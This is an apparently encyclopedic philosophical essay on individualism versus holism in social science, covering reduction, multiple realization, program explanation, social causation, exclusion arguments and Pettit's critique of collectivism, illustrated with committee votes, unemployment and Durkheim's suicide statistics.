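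Holists can object that the concession gives away the main point, because a person is a president only if there is something to preside over. The objection is fair if the aim is to show that people without institutions could make up a society, but it has less force if the aim is to connect two existing theories, one about organizations and the other about persons in their roles. Zahle's criticism therefore succeeds against any argument that infers irreducibility directly from multiple realization. Individualists who want a base with no social content still face Kincaid's dilemma, and the previous section showed how hard it is to agree on such a base.

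### Easier standards of reduction

A reductionist might ask for less than Nagel did. Kincaid argued in 1986 that this strategy also fails, but some philosophers think that supervenience already implies a kind of reduction. Bacon (1986), in *Supervenience, necessary coextension, and reducibility*, argues that most forms of supervenience imply that each higher-level property necessarily applies in the same cases as some lower-level property. Such a match can be a good reason to identify the two properties, which would make the higher level reducible in principle. In the committee example, the matching lower-level property is having voted in one of the sixteen winning patterns. Given the members and the rule, the committee necessarily passes a motion exactly when its members have this property.

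Kincaid's denial is compatible with much of this. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* holds that if one domain strongly supervenes on another, all the truths about the first are derivable from truths about the second, perhaps with the help of principles that only experience can establish. The article also holds that multiple realization defeats Nagel's model. The two claims are consistent because one can derive each truth separately, from a different set of individual facts, without deriving a general law. Elliott Sober, in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999), recalls defending reductionism about single occurrences while rejecting it about higher-level laws. Someone could likewise hold that facts about five people account for a committee's vote on Tuesday, but that no theory about individuals yields the laws of committee behaviour.

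As the previous section noted, Sider showed that the matching description might be infinitely long, and no social scientist could use an infinitely long bridge law. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience without Reducibility*, examines whether global supervenience implies that the higher-level properties are definable at all, and points out that standard non-reductive views of mind and ethics presuppose that it does not. So "reducible in principle" may mean only that a matching property exists, which is much less than the bridge laws Nagel wanted for reducing one theory to another.

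Another proposal, from the philosopher of science Kenneth Schaffner, is to derive a corrected version of the social theory instead of the original. Hansson Wahlberg objects that nobody has said clearly how similar the corrected theory must be to the original, and that if the original was wrong, the new theory has replaced it, not reduced it. The second objection seems less worrying for an individualist, who may be happy to replace some sociology but then has to show that the replacement is better sociology.

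### Is a committee identical to its members?

Hansson Wahlberg agrees that the social sciences are irreducible but thinks multiple realization is the wrong reason. He disputes the assumption, which Kincaid shared with many reductionists, that each particular social object is identical to some individuals. On this assumption, the park committee is simply its five members, suitably related, and only the general type "committee" resists reduction. The usual bridge law depends on the assumption because the same x appears on both sides, so the thing that is a committee must also be the thing that satisfies one of the descriptions of individuals.

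Identifying the committee with the five people raises several problems. The people existed before the town set up the committee, so the committee would have existed before its own creation. Members can retire and be replaced while the committee carries on, but these five people cannot become a different five. And if the same five also make up the finance committee, both committees would be the same five people, and therefore the same committee. The jurist William Jethro Brown made this last point in 1905, observing that the same people may register as two companies, which the law treats as distinct.

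Some metaphysicians think that people have temporal parts, such as the part that existed in the 1990s, in roughly the way they have arms and legs. A reductionist who accepts this can identify the committee with a sum of its members' periods of service. This gives the committee the right starting date and allows its membership to change. But two committees might have the same members for as long as both exist. Hansson Wahlberg borrows Gabriel Uzquiano's example of a club whose members are always exactly the serving justices of the Supreme Court. The club and the Court would have all the same parts.

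The reductionist's last option is to count relations as parts. Five people related by their duties over parks would then differ from the same five related by their duties over money. Hansson Wahlberg replies that duties, rights and commitments are obscure parts for a committee to have, and he doubts that reductionists would want to include them. This is the least secure step in his argument, because individualists have mostly insisted that relations belong in the supervenience base, and some may accept them as parts of a committee.

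If he is right, a committee consists of its members but is not identical to them, and five people do not have the property of being a committee. They therefore cannot realize that property in the sense the usual argument requires. Reduction still fails, because he requires bridge laws to state identities. He thinks a mere correlation leaves us with two sets of things instead of one and doesn't explain why they go together.

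But Nagel accepted bridge laws that state only correlations, and by that standard multiple realization is again an objection. Hansson Wahlberg proposes bridge laws that link a social object to people related in one way, or another, or another. This is still a list of alternatives joined by "or", so the earlier worries about using such a list in a law still apply. His criticism therefore undermines multiple realization as an argument about what social objects are, but much less as an argument about whether social laws can be derived.

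He also leaves open whether there are any committees in this sense. An individualist could deny it and speak only of people who meet, vote and treat the result as binding. There would then be no committee to equate with anybody, but the individualist would have to explain what social scientists are doing when they cite committees in their explanations.

### Does supervenience guarantee full explanation?

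Even if no social theory reduces to a theory about individuals, a theory about individuals might still explain everything that happens. Kincaid's second claim was that supervenience does not guarantee this. In general he is clearly right, as the earlier example of the sum and the T-shirt showed.

The individualist can fairly say that social facts depend on people more substantially than sums depend on T-shirts. Suppose we know what each member of the committee wanted and how each voted. Three were tired of the noise and voted yes, and the other two voted no. Given the rule, this explains why the motion passed. Kincaid (1988), in *Supervenience and explanation*, agreed, against Putnam and others, that lower-level theories do explain. But he thought they may leave open important questions about laws and counterfactuals.

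For example, would the motion have passed if one of the three had stayed at home? Would a different committee, with other members and another procedure, have closed its park under the same pressure? Answering the first question requires knowing how votes determine results, but supervenience guarantees only that some function from votes to results exists. Answering the second requires a generalization that covers committees realized in different ways, which a complete description of these five people does not contain. Kincaid made this point in 1990, saying that merely describing the supervenience base leaves numerous questions unanswered.

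An individualist can add the missing function and a theory of other committees. Kincaid does not show that this is impossible, and his 1988 paper sketches empirical conditions under which a lower-level theory would explain fully. He concludes only that one has to show that those conditions hold. This conclusion also depends on a demanding sense of "fully". If a full explanation must answer every question about what would have happened otherwise, then explanations that cite only social facts fall short too. For example, someone who knows that budget cuts make committees close parks does not know which member changed her mind.

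Tuomela (1990), in *Methodological Individualism and Explanation*, attacked this part of Kincaid's case. He took Kincaid's main reason to be that theories about individuals cannot adequately explain social kinds, and answered that individualists can reinterpret talk of such kinds. The reinterpretation will sometimes provide a direct counterpart for a social kind, but Tuomela argued that it need not. An individualist might explain the locked gates by what the officials believed and were willing to do, without a term that matches "committee".

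Kincaid replied with the dilemma about presupposition and multiple realization. He added that Tuomela's willingness to do without social kinds was nearly self-refuting, and implausible without a detailed empirical critique of the social sciences, which Tuomela had not provided. Tuomela seems to have the stronger argument about single events, because one can explain why these gates were locked without a bridge law for "committee". But Kincaid's argument seems stronger for generalizations, since a reinterpretation that drops a social kind also drops any laws that mention it, unless the individualist can find replacements that predict equally well. Even if Tuomela could reinterpret every social term successfully, his explanations would depend on those reinterpretations, which supervenience alone does not supply.

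## Can a social fact explain what facts about individuals do not?

Kincaid's argument left open what a theory about individuals might miss. In the early 1990s, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave one answer, which was that a social explanation can give information that a list of individual causes lacks, even about a single event, and even when individuals alone cause that event.

Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, argue against the assumption that an explanation always improves as it becomes more detailed. They quote Elster's view that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". Anyone who agrees with Elster will treat an explanation that cites a recession as a stopgap until we know what the people involved were thinking. Jackson and Pettit use "ecumenism" for the view that a coarse and a detailed explanation of the same event can both be good,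 because someone who has one can still learn something from the other.

### Program explanation

Suppose that unemployment rises in a city and crime then rises too. We could explain the rise in crime by the rise in unemployment, or we could say that a, b and c lost their jobs, felt frustrated at having little money and no prospect of work, and began to steal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson and Pettit used this example to argue that the two explanations provide different information. The unemployment rate consists in particular people being out of work, so it is not an additional cause of the crime. But a rise in the rate makes it almost certain that some people will have the motive and opportunity to steal. If a, b and c had kept their jobs, other people would have lost theirs, and some of those people would have turned to crime.

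Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, by analogy with computers. When a computer adds two numbers, electrical currents produce the result. The program ensures that suitable currents flow, but is not itself a current. Similarly, a social property programs for an effect if its presence ensures, or makes very likely, that some individuals will produce the effect, whoever they turn out to be.

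Some invented figures make the idea more precise. Suppose that 1,000 people lose their jobs, and that each of them independently has a 1% chance of committing a burglary as a result. The chance of at least one extra burglary is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

On average, ten of the thousand will become burglars. These particular ten were very unlikely to be the ones who did, but some extra burglaries were almost bound to happen. Someone who knows only the ten names and motives does not know that extra burglaries were so likely. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the social explanation gives "modally comparative" information, about what the actual world has in common with many other possible worlds. The list of names gives "modally contrastive" information, about what sets the actual world apart from the others.

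Whether a social property programs for an effect is an empirical question. In the United States, crime kept falling after 2008 even though unemployment roughly doubled, so rising unemployment does not always ensure rising crime. At most it does so under further conditions, which a good explanation would have to mention.

Van Bouwel and Erik Weber objected that practical purposes determine which kind of information is more interesting. A detective wants the names, while a minister considering whether to fund a jobs scheme wants to know whether crime would have risen anyway. This seems right, but it does little to weaken Jackson and Pettit's argument, which only requires that someone, such as the minister, has a good reason to want the comparative information.

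More seriously, one can often give the comparative information without a social term. The unemployment rate is the number of people who want work and have none, divided by the number who have work or want it. An individualist can give the same information as the rate by saying that a thousand people lost their jobs, without saying who they were. Several of the social facts that Jackson and Pettit list in *Structural Explanation in Social Theory* (2023, first published in 1992) are also counts of people, such as the worldwide fall in the number of smokers. The unemployment example is therefore good evidence against Elster's preference for detail but weak evidence for explanatory holism. A holist needs social properties that nobody can describe without social terms. Kincaid thought "bureaucracy" was one, because it is multiply realized.

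### When the social property is the cause

In "Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science" (2013), Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argued that a social property, rather than the particular individual facts that realize it, is sometimes the cause of an event. This goes further than Jackson and Pettit, who did not claim that the unemployment rate produces crime.

Their position combines supervenience individualism and causal-explanatory holism, which many people take to be opposed. The first is ontological individualism stated as supervenience. The second is the view that some events have social causes, which an explanation must cite. Zahle (2019), in *Limits to levels in the methodological individualism–holism debate*, quotes their description of supervenience as a "no mystery constraint on social facts". Someone who accepts this constraint can cite a church or a state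 as a cause without positing anything over and above people.

List and Spiekermann define a cause as something that systematically makes a difference to its effect. Let S be a social property, E the effect, and I the arrangement of individuals that realizes S on this occasion. Then S causes E if

1. whenever S is present, other things being equal, E occurs; and
2. if S had been absent, E would not have occurred.

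They call the relation "microrealization-robust" if E would still have occurred had some other arrangement realized S. In that case, I is not the cause of E. It fails the second condition because, without it, another arrangement would have realized S and E would still have occurred.

Suppose that the park committee's five members vote four to one to close the park, with the chair in the majority, and that officials lock the gates when, and only when, such a motion passes. The motion's passing then meets both conditions. We can test whether it is robust by reversing one vote, the smallest possible change. Reversing any of the four votes in favour gives a result of three to two, and reversing the vote against gives five to nil. The motion passes and the officials lock the gates in all five cases, so the cause is the motion's passing rather than the exact pattern of votes.

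Now suppose that a groundsman has the only key. He ignores the committee's decisions and locks the gates if he hears that the chair voted for closure. The vote is again four to one with the chair in favour, so the groundsman locks the gates. If the chair alone had voted the other way, the motion would still have passed, by three to two, but the gates would have stayed open. So the motion's passing fails the first condition. It also fails the second. The smallest change that would defeat the motion is to reverse two of the four yes votes. There are six ways to do this, and in three of them the chair still votes yes and the groundsman still locks the gates. The chair's vote makes the difference here, so it is wrong to cite the committee's decision as the cause.

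List and Spiekermann's own example is the failure of the Copenhagen climate summit, which they attribute partly to the large number of parties and the lack of a common interest. They think the summit would have failed for these reasons even if the individuals had been somewhat different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this example as anecdotal. Nearly two hundred parties reached an agreement in Paris in 2015, so the number of parties did not by itself make agreement impossible. The lack of a common interest may be a better explanation, but it is closer to a fact about what the parties wanted.

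Even the first park case falls short of explanatory holism, for the same reason as the unemployment example. The fact that at least three members voted yes also makes a difference to whether the officials lock the gates, and it is equally robust. The case therefore only counts against explanations that cite the exact pattern of votes. It would support holism better if the officials would have locked the gates after any form of approval, since no count of votes covers every form (see the previous section). How much holism List and Spiekermann's conditions support therefore depends, as Kincaid's argument did, on whether such varied cases have anything in common at the level of individuals.

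### The exclusion objection

Jaegwon Kim developed his exclusion argument for the mind, but it challenges all causes of this kind. In the committee's case, the members' votes fix whether the motion passes, and those votes, together with the officials' dispositions, are enough to get the gates locked. An event can have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him, but it would be odd if every effect of a social fact were like that. The argument concludes that the passing of the motion makes no causal contribution of its own to the locking of the gates.

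In papers from 2002 and 2003, Keith Sawyer defended "nonreductive individualism." He held that only individuals exist, but that a social property such as being a church, which different societies realize in very different ways, can be irreducible and can have effects, including effects on individuals. Jens Greve used Kim's argument against him in "Emergence in Sociology" (2012). A church's members bring about whatever the church brings about on a given Sunday. Other congregations realize the same property differently, but that adds nothing to the powers at work in this one. On Greve's argument, Sawyer must either grant the church powers beyond those of its members and their relations, which means giving up individualism, or deny it such powers and give up irreducible social causes.

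Jackson and Pettit can avoid the choice by conceding that individuals produce everything and claiming only that social properties are relevant to explaining it. *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) objects that their account offers no importantly new treatment of the underlying problem of how the social sciences can have a legitimate place alongside physics. This seems fair as a complaint about causation, since Jackson and Pettit accept that social properties produce nothing. But the minister still learns something from a program explanation, whether or not the unemployment rate counts as a cause.

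List and Peter Menzies gave a bolder reply in "Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle" (2009). They used the difference-making account of causation, on which a cause must make a difference to its effect, not just be enough for it. The exact pattern of four votes to one was enough to get the gates locked, but the officials would have locked them without it. On this account the pattern is not a cause, so it cannot exclude the motion's passing from being one. List and Menzies showed that exclusion holds in some cases and fails in others, and that it can work in either direction. The motion's passing excludes the exact pattern when the officials follow the committee, but the chair's vote excludes the motion's passing when the groundsman listens only for that vote. If the committee required unanimity, neither the pattern nor the result would exclude the other, because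 a motion could pass only with five yes votes.

In the four-to-one vote, reversing any single vote leaves the gates locked, so no member's vote made a difference. The reply therefore seems to imply that no member's vote was a cause of the closure, which is hard to believe of the four who voted for it. Someone who thinks a cause must produce its effect will say that List and Menzies have changed the subject, and Greve can insist that he was asking what produces the locking of the gates. The disagreement is then about causation in general, and further facts about committees are unlikely to settle it.

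However, an individualist should hesitate before relying on exclusion. If a member's neural states fix what she wants and are enough to make her hand go up, then by the same reasoning her wanting the park closed adds nothing to the explanation, and the individualist's explanation fails along with the holist's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument, which Jackson and Pettit among others have used against the idea that explanations in terms of smaller parts are always better. If they were, biological explanations would be better than psychological ones, and chemical explanations would be better still. An individualist who wants to stop at persons needs a separate reason for stopping there. Weber had one, since he thought that we understand actions through the reasons people have for them. The regress argument removes one reason for rejecting social explanations,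 but it doesn't show when we need them.

### Are there two levels of explanation?

Zahle argues against describing the dispute about explanation in terms of levels. Talk of exclusion suggests such a description, with individual causes on one level and social causes on the level above. The description would be accurate only if the social world divided into an individual and a social level, and if each explanation cited things from just one of them. She grants the first condition for the sake of argument but denies the second.

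Since the 1950s, most methodological individualists have allowed explanations to mention more than people's beliefs, wishes and movements. An explanation can mention a social role, for example that every television station is interviewing party leaders because the prime minister has resigned. It can also mention the weather, for example that runners called off a race because heavy rain led them to think it was too risky. Many individualists also allow institutions, as when someone explains a revolt by saying that three people in a dictatorship convinced the others that they would be better off without the dictator. On the usual supervenience picture, roles and institutions belong to the social level, and rain presumably belongs to some physical level below the individual one. So none of these explanations stays on the individual level, though their defenders count all three as individualist.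 Zahle quotes Lars Udehn's judgment that the version allowing institutions is the dominant form of methodological individualism in political science and the new institutional economics.

Zahle argues that individualist explanations can cite a dictatorship because they are organized around what people do, and mention things like rain or a dictatorship only where these helped or hindered somebody's action. Only a holist may explain one social fact by another without mentioning people, or cite things like a crime rate or the density of a social network. She also considers whether a different theory of levels would help. If the theory puts institutions on the social level, explanations that mix people and institutions still span two levels. If it puts them on the individual level, a standard holist explanation that cites only a government becomes an individual-level explanation.

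Zahle concludes that holists who argue only against the narrow kind of individualism are mainly attacking straw men. In the unemployment example, an individualist of the broader kind could say that the steelworks closed and its former workers, with no other employer in town, turned to theft. That conveys some of the comparative information Jackson and Pettit had in mind, because anyone else laid off there would have faced the same lack of work. A holist then has to show that the unemployment rate explains something the behaviour of people in those circumstances does not, which is harder than showing that it explains more than a list of the people involved.

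But defenders of the broader individualism win this argument partly by giving up explanatory individualism as defined earlier. If the closing of the steelworks is a social fact, the explanation does not rest on facts about individuals alone. Zahle may be right that these defenders deserve the name "individualist", but they would still be accepting partly social explanations.

### Which thesis entails which?

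None of the three individualist theses entails either of the others. We can show that one thesis does not entail another by describing a coherent case, real or hypothetical, in which the first is true and the second is false.

| If this is true | this can still be false | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological individualism | Explanatory individualism | Individuals fix which organizations are bureaucracies, but bureaucracies have nothing in common that a theory about individuals can describe. No such theory explains why they are all slow. |
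| Ontological individualism | Methodological individualism | Bread prices rise in a sixteenth-century town and riots follow. What people did and wanted fixes all the social facts, but no record of the rioters' motives survives, so historians learn more by comparing prices across towns. |
| Explanatory individualism | Ontological individualism | By a law of nature, a separate group spirit arises whenever people gather. The gathering explains the spirit, but under other laws the same people would gather without one. |
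| Explanatory individualism | Methodological individualism | The rioters' motives would explain the riots fully, but nobody can now discover them. |
| Methodological individualism | Ontological individualism | The thickness of ballot cards helps to fix who won an election, as Epstein argued, but political scientists still learn most by studying voters and officials. |
| Methodological individualism | Explanatory individualism | Looking for individual mechanisms is the best way to expose accidental correlations, but some of the explanations that survive the search cite social properties that nothing about individuals can replace. |

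The group spirit is a counterexample only if a causal explanation can be a full explanation. If fully explaining a social fact also requires saying what it consists in, the gathering does not fully explain the spirit, because the spirit does not consist in people gathering. On this stricter reading, explanatory individualism does entail ontological individualism. Ontological individualism does not entail explanatory individualism on either reading.

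The bureaucracy case only has to be possible to show that ontological individualism does not entail explanatory individualism, so the entailment would still fail even if Jackson, Pettit, List and Spiekermann were wrong about every actual example. Whether explanatory individualism is true of the actual social world is a separate question. Their arguments show that the most detailed explanation is often not the best, but give much less support to the claim that the better explanation has to use social terms.

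This matters for the rule that social scientists should seek individual mechanisms. In the 1980s Elster and Little, among others, defended a demanding version of the rule, which requires every purely social explanation to be backed by an account of the mechanism through individuals. If a historian says that an economic depression was the main reason a war broke out, they would ask how the depression changed what particular people believed and did. The fact that wars consist of what people do cannot justify making this demand in every case. Explanatory individualism could not justify it alone either, because a rule about research must also reflect the effort required and the evidence available. The philosopher Todd Jones pointed out that a social explanation is sometimes easier to establish and teach than one describing all the individuals.

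The rule is easier to defend as a rule of thumb, which Ylikoski thought was the best its defenders could hope for. Ross (2023) notes that people still disagree about whether social structure or individual choice is responsible for outcomes such as health and economic patterns, and asks what could justify giving either priority. In the unemployment example, knowing the mechanism would matter a great deal to the minister. If people steal because they have no money, higher benefits might reduce crime without creating jobs, but if they steal because they have nothing to do all day, higher benefits might not help.

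Holists have their own reason to study individuals. A social cause is robust if other arrangements of individuals would have had the same effect, and this is hard to check without finding out what people respond to. The groundsman might lock the gates because the chair voted for closure, rather than because the committee did. If the chair is nearly always on the winning side, the record would look just like that of a town whose officials obey the committee, and a researcher might have to ask the groundsman why he locks the gates.

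## Do social laws override the psychology of individuals?

Collectivism, as Philip Pettit defines it, is the view that some social regularities hold whatever the people concerned believe and want. Individualism denies this and holds that no social law overrides the ordinary psychology of individuals, where a law is a regularity that holds reliably and not by accident. Pettit calls the dispute vertical because it concerns how a society's laws bear on the individuals below them, not how individuals bear on one another. An individualist can accept that a rise in unemployment makes a rise in crime almost certain, because each new burglar still has beliefs and desires that make sense of what he does.

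Pettit defended this thesis in *The common mind* (1993) and returned to it in 2014. He thinks our ordinary picture of ourselves as more or less rational is at stake. On that picture, people mostly do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, so we can understand a neighbour's vote to close the park by learning that she wants to sleep. The autonomy involved is modest, since a woman whose upbringing gave her all her desires still has it if she acts on them. She lacks it only if a social law determines what she does regardless of what she thinks and wants.

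Daniel Little (2023), in *Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, doubts that the actor's freedom matters much to sociologists. He thinks they care more about whether explanations should start from individuals or from structures, and that Jackson and Pettit conflated this question with the one about freedom. The two questions are different, but Pettit's question about freedom still matters to sociologists to some extent, because if people's reasons had no bearing on what they did, there would be little point in asking the groundsman why he locks the gates.

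### Durkheim's suicide rates

Pettit's main example of a collectivist is Émile Durkheim. In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim pointed out that each European country had its own suicide rate, which changed little from year to year even though different people died. He concluded that collective tendencies are forces as real as cosmic ones, and that they act on individuals from outside. Pettit reads this as the claim that social forces can override individual psychology. On such a view, a man's debts or despair may help explain why he in particular killed himself, but not his country's suicide rate.

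Pettit's reading of Durkheim is hard to dismiss, because Durkheim insisted that direct psychological explanations of social facts are always false. A milder reading is still possible. Durkheim argued that suicide is more common where people have weaker ties to a church or a family, and weak ties could lead to suicide by making people lonely, which would leave ordinary psychology intact.

### Overriding and outflanking

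Suppose every town committee closes its park in the year after a riot. If this is an ordinary social law, it holds because members fear another riot and think closing the park will prevent one. We can derive the law from psychological laws and the circumstances in which they operate.

A social law that overrode individual psychology would be inconsistent with psychological laws. Suppose the members want the park open and believe that voting no would keep it open. Psychological laws predict that they will keep their hands down, but the overriding social law would make their hands go up anyway.

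An outflanking law would be consistent with psychology, but we could not derive it from psychology. Each committee member would vote as he or she wished, but something would ensure that, after a riot, the committee consisted of people who wished to close the park. In *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science*, Pettit (2000) describes this as a priority of social laws, which assures us that whoever is around will be disposed to act as the laws require.

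Let P be the psychological laws, C the circumstances and L the social law. Then:

- L is an ordinary social law if P and C together entail L.
- L overrides psychology if P, C and L cannot all be true.
- L outflanks psychology if all three can be true, but P and C do not entail L.

Pettit remarks that neither overriding nor outflanking laws would supervene on psychological laws as these operate in various circumstances, so two worlds could have the same psychological laws operating in the same circumstances but different social laws. For example, committees could always close their parks after riots in one world but not in the other. For an overriding law, this makes sense only if we read psychological laws as holding unless something interferes. Otherwise, the world with the overriding law would have different psychological laws.

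### Is there any need for a social force?

Pettit argues that we do not need a new force to explain social life. He compares collectivism to the belief in a *vis vitalis*, or life force, which people held before they understood the chemical basis of life. He thinks people with familiar attitudes and relations to one another are enough to make a society.

The comparison is a little too favorable to individualists, because chemists eventually explained much of what the life force was supposed to explain, while social scientists have derived few social regularities from psychology. A better reason to doubt that overriding forces exist is that they would have to make people act against their wishes, for instance by raising the hand of someone who wanted to keep it down. It is quite unclear how a suicide rate or a class structure could do that. A social force that changes people's beliefs and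 desires, as a sermon or an advertisement does, leaves psychology intact. This reasoning does not apply to outflanking laws, which do not require anyone to act against their wishes.

Pettit also argues that no data require us to posit such a force. Durkheim's steady rates seem to be a counterexample, but steadiness is just what we should expect when many people act separately. Suppose that each of 30 million people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of suicide in a given year. The expected number of suicides is 3,000, and the standard deviation is

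√(30,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 55.

In about 95 years out of 100, the total will be within 110 of 3,000, or less than 4% either way. The total stays this steady without anyone being forced to act to keep it there.

If a social force fixed the yearly number of suicides, the figures would be steadier than they are, because whenever one person decided to live, someone else would have to die. So statistics could in principle support this crudest form of collectivism. A subtler collectivist could say that the force fixes each person's chance of suicide rather than the total. The yearly totals would then look the same whether the force worked through people's reasons or bypassed them, so we would have to study individuals to find out which.

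### Obedience and convention

Experiments on obedience might seem to provide the missing data. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to punish another man with electric shocks, which they did not know were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage, even though many of them objected. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued that in everyday life, too, shared "frames", or understandings of the kind of encounter they are in, lead people to do what the situation requires even when they would prefer not to.

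Paprzycka (2013), in *Kolektywizm w poziomie*, reports that Pettit accepts such findings but denies that they refute ordinary psychology. In his view, psychology describes how people act in favourable conditions, and the findings reveal unfavourable ones, so they improve our psychology without undermining it. Paprzycka objects that this is somewhat ad hoc. If we blame every counterexample on unfavourable conditions, the claim that people act on their own beliefs and desires risks becoming empty. The reply works especially badly against Goffman, who thought frames were the normal condition and their breakdown abnormal.

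She is right about Goffman, but individualists do not have to rely on unfavourable conditions. In another version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of the volunteers continued to the end. The volunteers seem to have wanted to avoid confronting the experimenter, and this desire competed with their desire not to hurt anyone. This explanation has content because it predicts that obedience will fall when confrontation becomes easier to avoid.

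Paprzycka also offers an alternative to the individualist's psychology, on which people may sometimes act on another person's desire without acting on any desire of their own. For example, a man reading on a park bench moves over when a stranger asks him to, hardly looking up from his book. The argument that he must have wanted to oblige, since he would not have moved if he had not wanted to, is ambiguous. Not wanting to move can mean wanting to stay, or only having no desire to move. A desire to stay might have kept him in place, but it does not follow that merely lacking a desire to move would have done so.

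This is a serious challenge to the assumption that everyone always acts on their own desires. She presents it as support for collectivism, but the support is rather indirect. The stranger's desire is still an individual's desire, and we can still understand why the man moved. If people do act in this way, other people limit their autonomy. We would need a further argument to show that any social law holds regardless of what everyone involved wants.

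### Treating people as conversable

Pettit's remaining argument is that collectivism conflicts with our practice of treating each other as conversable, which roughly means expecting that we can reason together. If a committee member plans to vote for closure, we can ask her why, tell her that the noise comes from the pub, and expect her either to answer or to reconsider. Reasoning with her would make little sense if a social law determined her vote regardless of her reasons.

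The conflict shows that collectivism would be hard to accept, but it doesn't show that collectivism is false. A collectivist could reply that conversation is a comforting ritual and that we are wrong about what it achieves. The argument is stronger if we add that the practice usually works, which collectivists would have to explain. People do change their votes when they learn where the noise comes from, and a promise made on Monday is a fairly good guide to what someone will do on Friday.

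An outflanking law is easier to reconcile with treating people as conversable. Each member of the committee could listen to reasons and sometimes change her mind. But if the law were strict, the neighbours who wanted the park open would never persuade enough members to change the result, so there would be no point in lobbying the committee.

### Group selection

Pettit considers a case in which a social law might seem to outflank psychology without any mysterious force. Suppose groups whose members unite against an outside threat are more likely to survive than groups whose members do not. After enough threats, nearly all the remaining groups will consist of people disposed to unite. It will then be a social law that threatened groups unite, and selection will have ensured that the remaining people conform to it.

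Imagine 1,000 villages, half of them with this disposition. In each raid, a village that unites has a 90% chance of surviving and a village that does not has a 60% chance. Assume that the survivors pass their dispositions on to their children and that nobody founds new villages. After ten raids, the expected numbers are

500 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 174 villages that unite, and 500 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 3 that do not.

The share of villages that unite has risen from 50% to about 98%, although no village has changed its ways.

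The villagers have not lost any autonomy. They unite because they see the danger and want to face it together. Some may die as a result, but even if uniting is against their interests, it is still what they want to do. Selection explains why most of the surviving villages contain people like this, but the villagers still act for their own reasons during a raid. Similarly, auditions explain why an orchestra's players can read music, but they do not make anyone play against their will.

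Whether this counts as an outflanking law depends on what we include in the circumstances. If we include the villagers' disposition to unite, psychology and the threat together entail that they will unite, and the law is an ordinary one. If we include only the threat, psychology does not entail the law, since the people of the lost villages also acted on their beliefs and desires. The first reading seems better, because psychological laws predict very little about people unless we know what they are disposed to want.

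Even on the second reading, the case does not threaten autonomy. Suppose that a pacifist persuades everyone in one village not to fight. The village will not unite in the next raid. Selection may make the village less likely to survive, but it will not stop the villagers from acting on their new beliefs. So a law that we cannot derive from psychology threatens autonomy only if it would hold even if people changed their minds.

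Paprzycka notes that Pettit appeals to evolution as a reason to expect people to act rationally on their beliefs and desires, since people who did so fared better. She answers that conformity also had advantages, because a newcomer who copies a group's habits benefits from what earlier generations learned. This supports her view that acting on other people's wishes is normal. But a tendency to conform is part of individual psychology, so a social law that results from it does not override psychology.

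### How the thesis differs from Currie's

Currie's thesis is that the individual facts, taken together, determine all the social facts. Pettit's thesis is about whether social laws leave individuals their autonomy. A world can satisfy Currie's thesis while violating Pettit's.

In the committee whose members' hands go up against their wishes, the five votes still determine whether the motion passes, just as they do in an ordinary committee, so the decision is no counterexample to Currie's thesis. Pettit's thesis is false, however, because a social law made the members vote as they did.

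One complication is whether social laws are themselves social facts. There could be a second world in which the same hands go up at the same times by coincidence rather than because of a law. If laws are only patterns in what happens, the two worlds have the same laws, and Currie's thesis holds. If laws are something more, the worlds differ in a social law without differing in any individual fact. Currie's thesis would then be true in this example only if we restricted it to particular facts, such as decisions and election results.

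Pettit nearly merges the two theses in his 2000 paper. He says that, for the anti-individualist, social life does not supervene on individual facts, because it could cease to exist while people kept their familiar attitudes and relations. This sounds like a denial of Currie's thesis. His remark about psychological laws distinguishes the two theses more clearly, because in the committee example psychology fails to account for a social law even though the votes fully account for the decision.

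Conversely, someone could consistently give up Currie's thesis that individual facts fix all the social facts and keep Pettit's vertical individualism. If Epstein is right about the ballot cards in the 2000 American election, Currie's thesis is false. But a thin card does not make anyone vote against their wishes, so the example does not threaten vertical individualism.

### Does anyone defend collectivism?

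A common complaint is that collectivism, defined in this way, has few real defenders, and the complaint has considerable merit. Saaristo (2007) wrote that methodological individualism dominates contemporary philosophy of the social sciences, and that philosophers generally expect any denial of it to involve an unacceptable ontology. Even self-declared opponents of individualism may not be collectivists. The philosopher Peter Winch said in 1958 that his views conflicted with Popper's individualism, but Pettit found no argument for collectivism in Winch's book, only a separate claim about how people depend on one another.

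Little is a more recent example. He believes that social structures have causal powers of their own that we need not reduce to facts about individuals. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled thousands of flights after delaying the replacement of inadequate software. Little explains the failure by features of the company and the pressure on it to report good quarterly results. But he rejects the view that social arrangements determine what individuals do, and his explanation does not require that Southwest's managers acted against their own beliefs and desires.

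Real collectivists were easier to find in the past. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote in 1857 that, in a given state of society, a certain number of people must kill themselves. In the 1960s the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser described individuals as mere bearers of economic relations, which at least sounds collectivist. Paprzycka also mentions the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, who argued in 1991 that the picture of people as rational agents is not an adequate basis for a theory of socialism. But Nowak may only be offering a different account of individual psychology, in which case he would not be a collectivist in Pettit's sense either.

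So some people had held the position Pettit attacked, but most holists can now accept his conclusion. It gives them no reason to stop citing institutions in explanations. In the paper that Little discusses, Jackson and Pettit accepted that history would often have gone much the same way with different people in it, and that social scientists often do better to begin with structures than with individuals. They called these claims the "true and attractive core of collectivism".

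## Does the capacity to think depend on other people?

Pettit's claim that no social law overrides our psychology leaves open whether we could have had that psychology alone. He calls this question horizontal because it concerns how individuals relate to one another. Atomists, in his sense, hold that no distinctive human mental capacity depends non-causally on social interaction. Social holists deny this, and Pettit does so because he thinks people depend non-causally on interaction with others for the capacity to think. Despite its name, social holism does not imply that social science needs social explanations.

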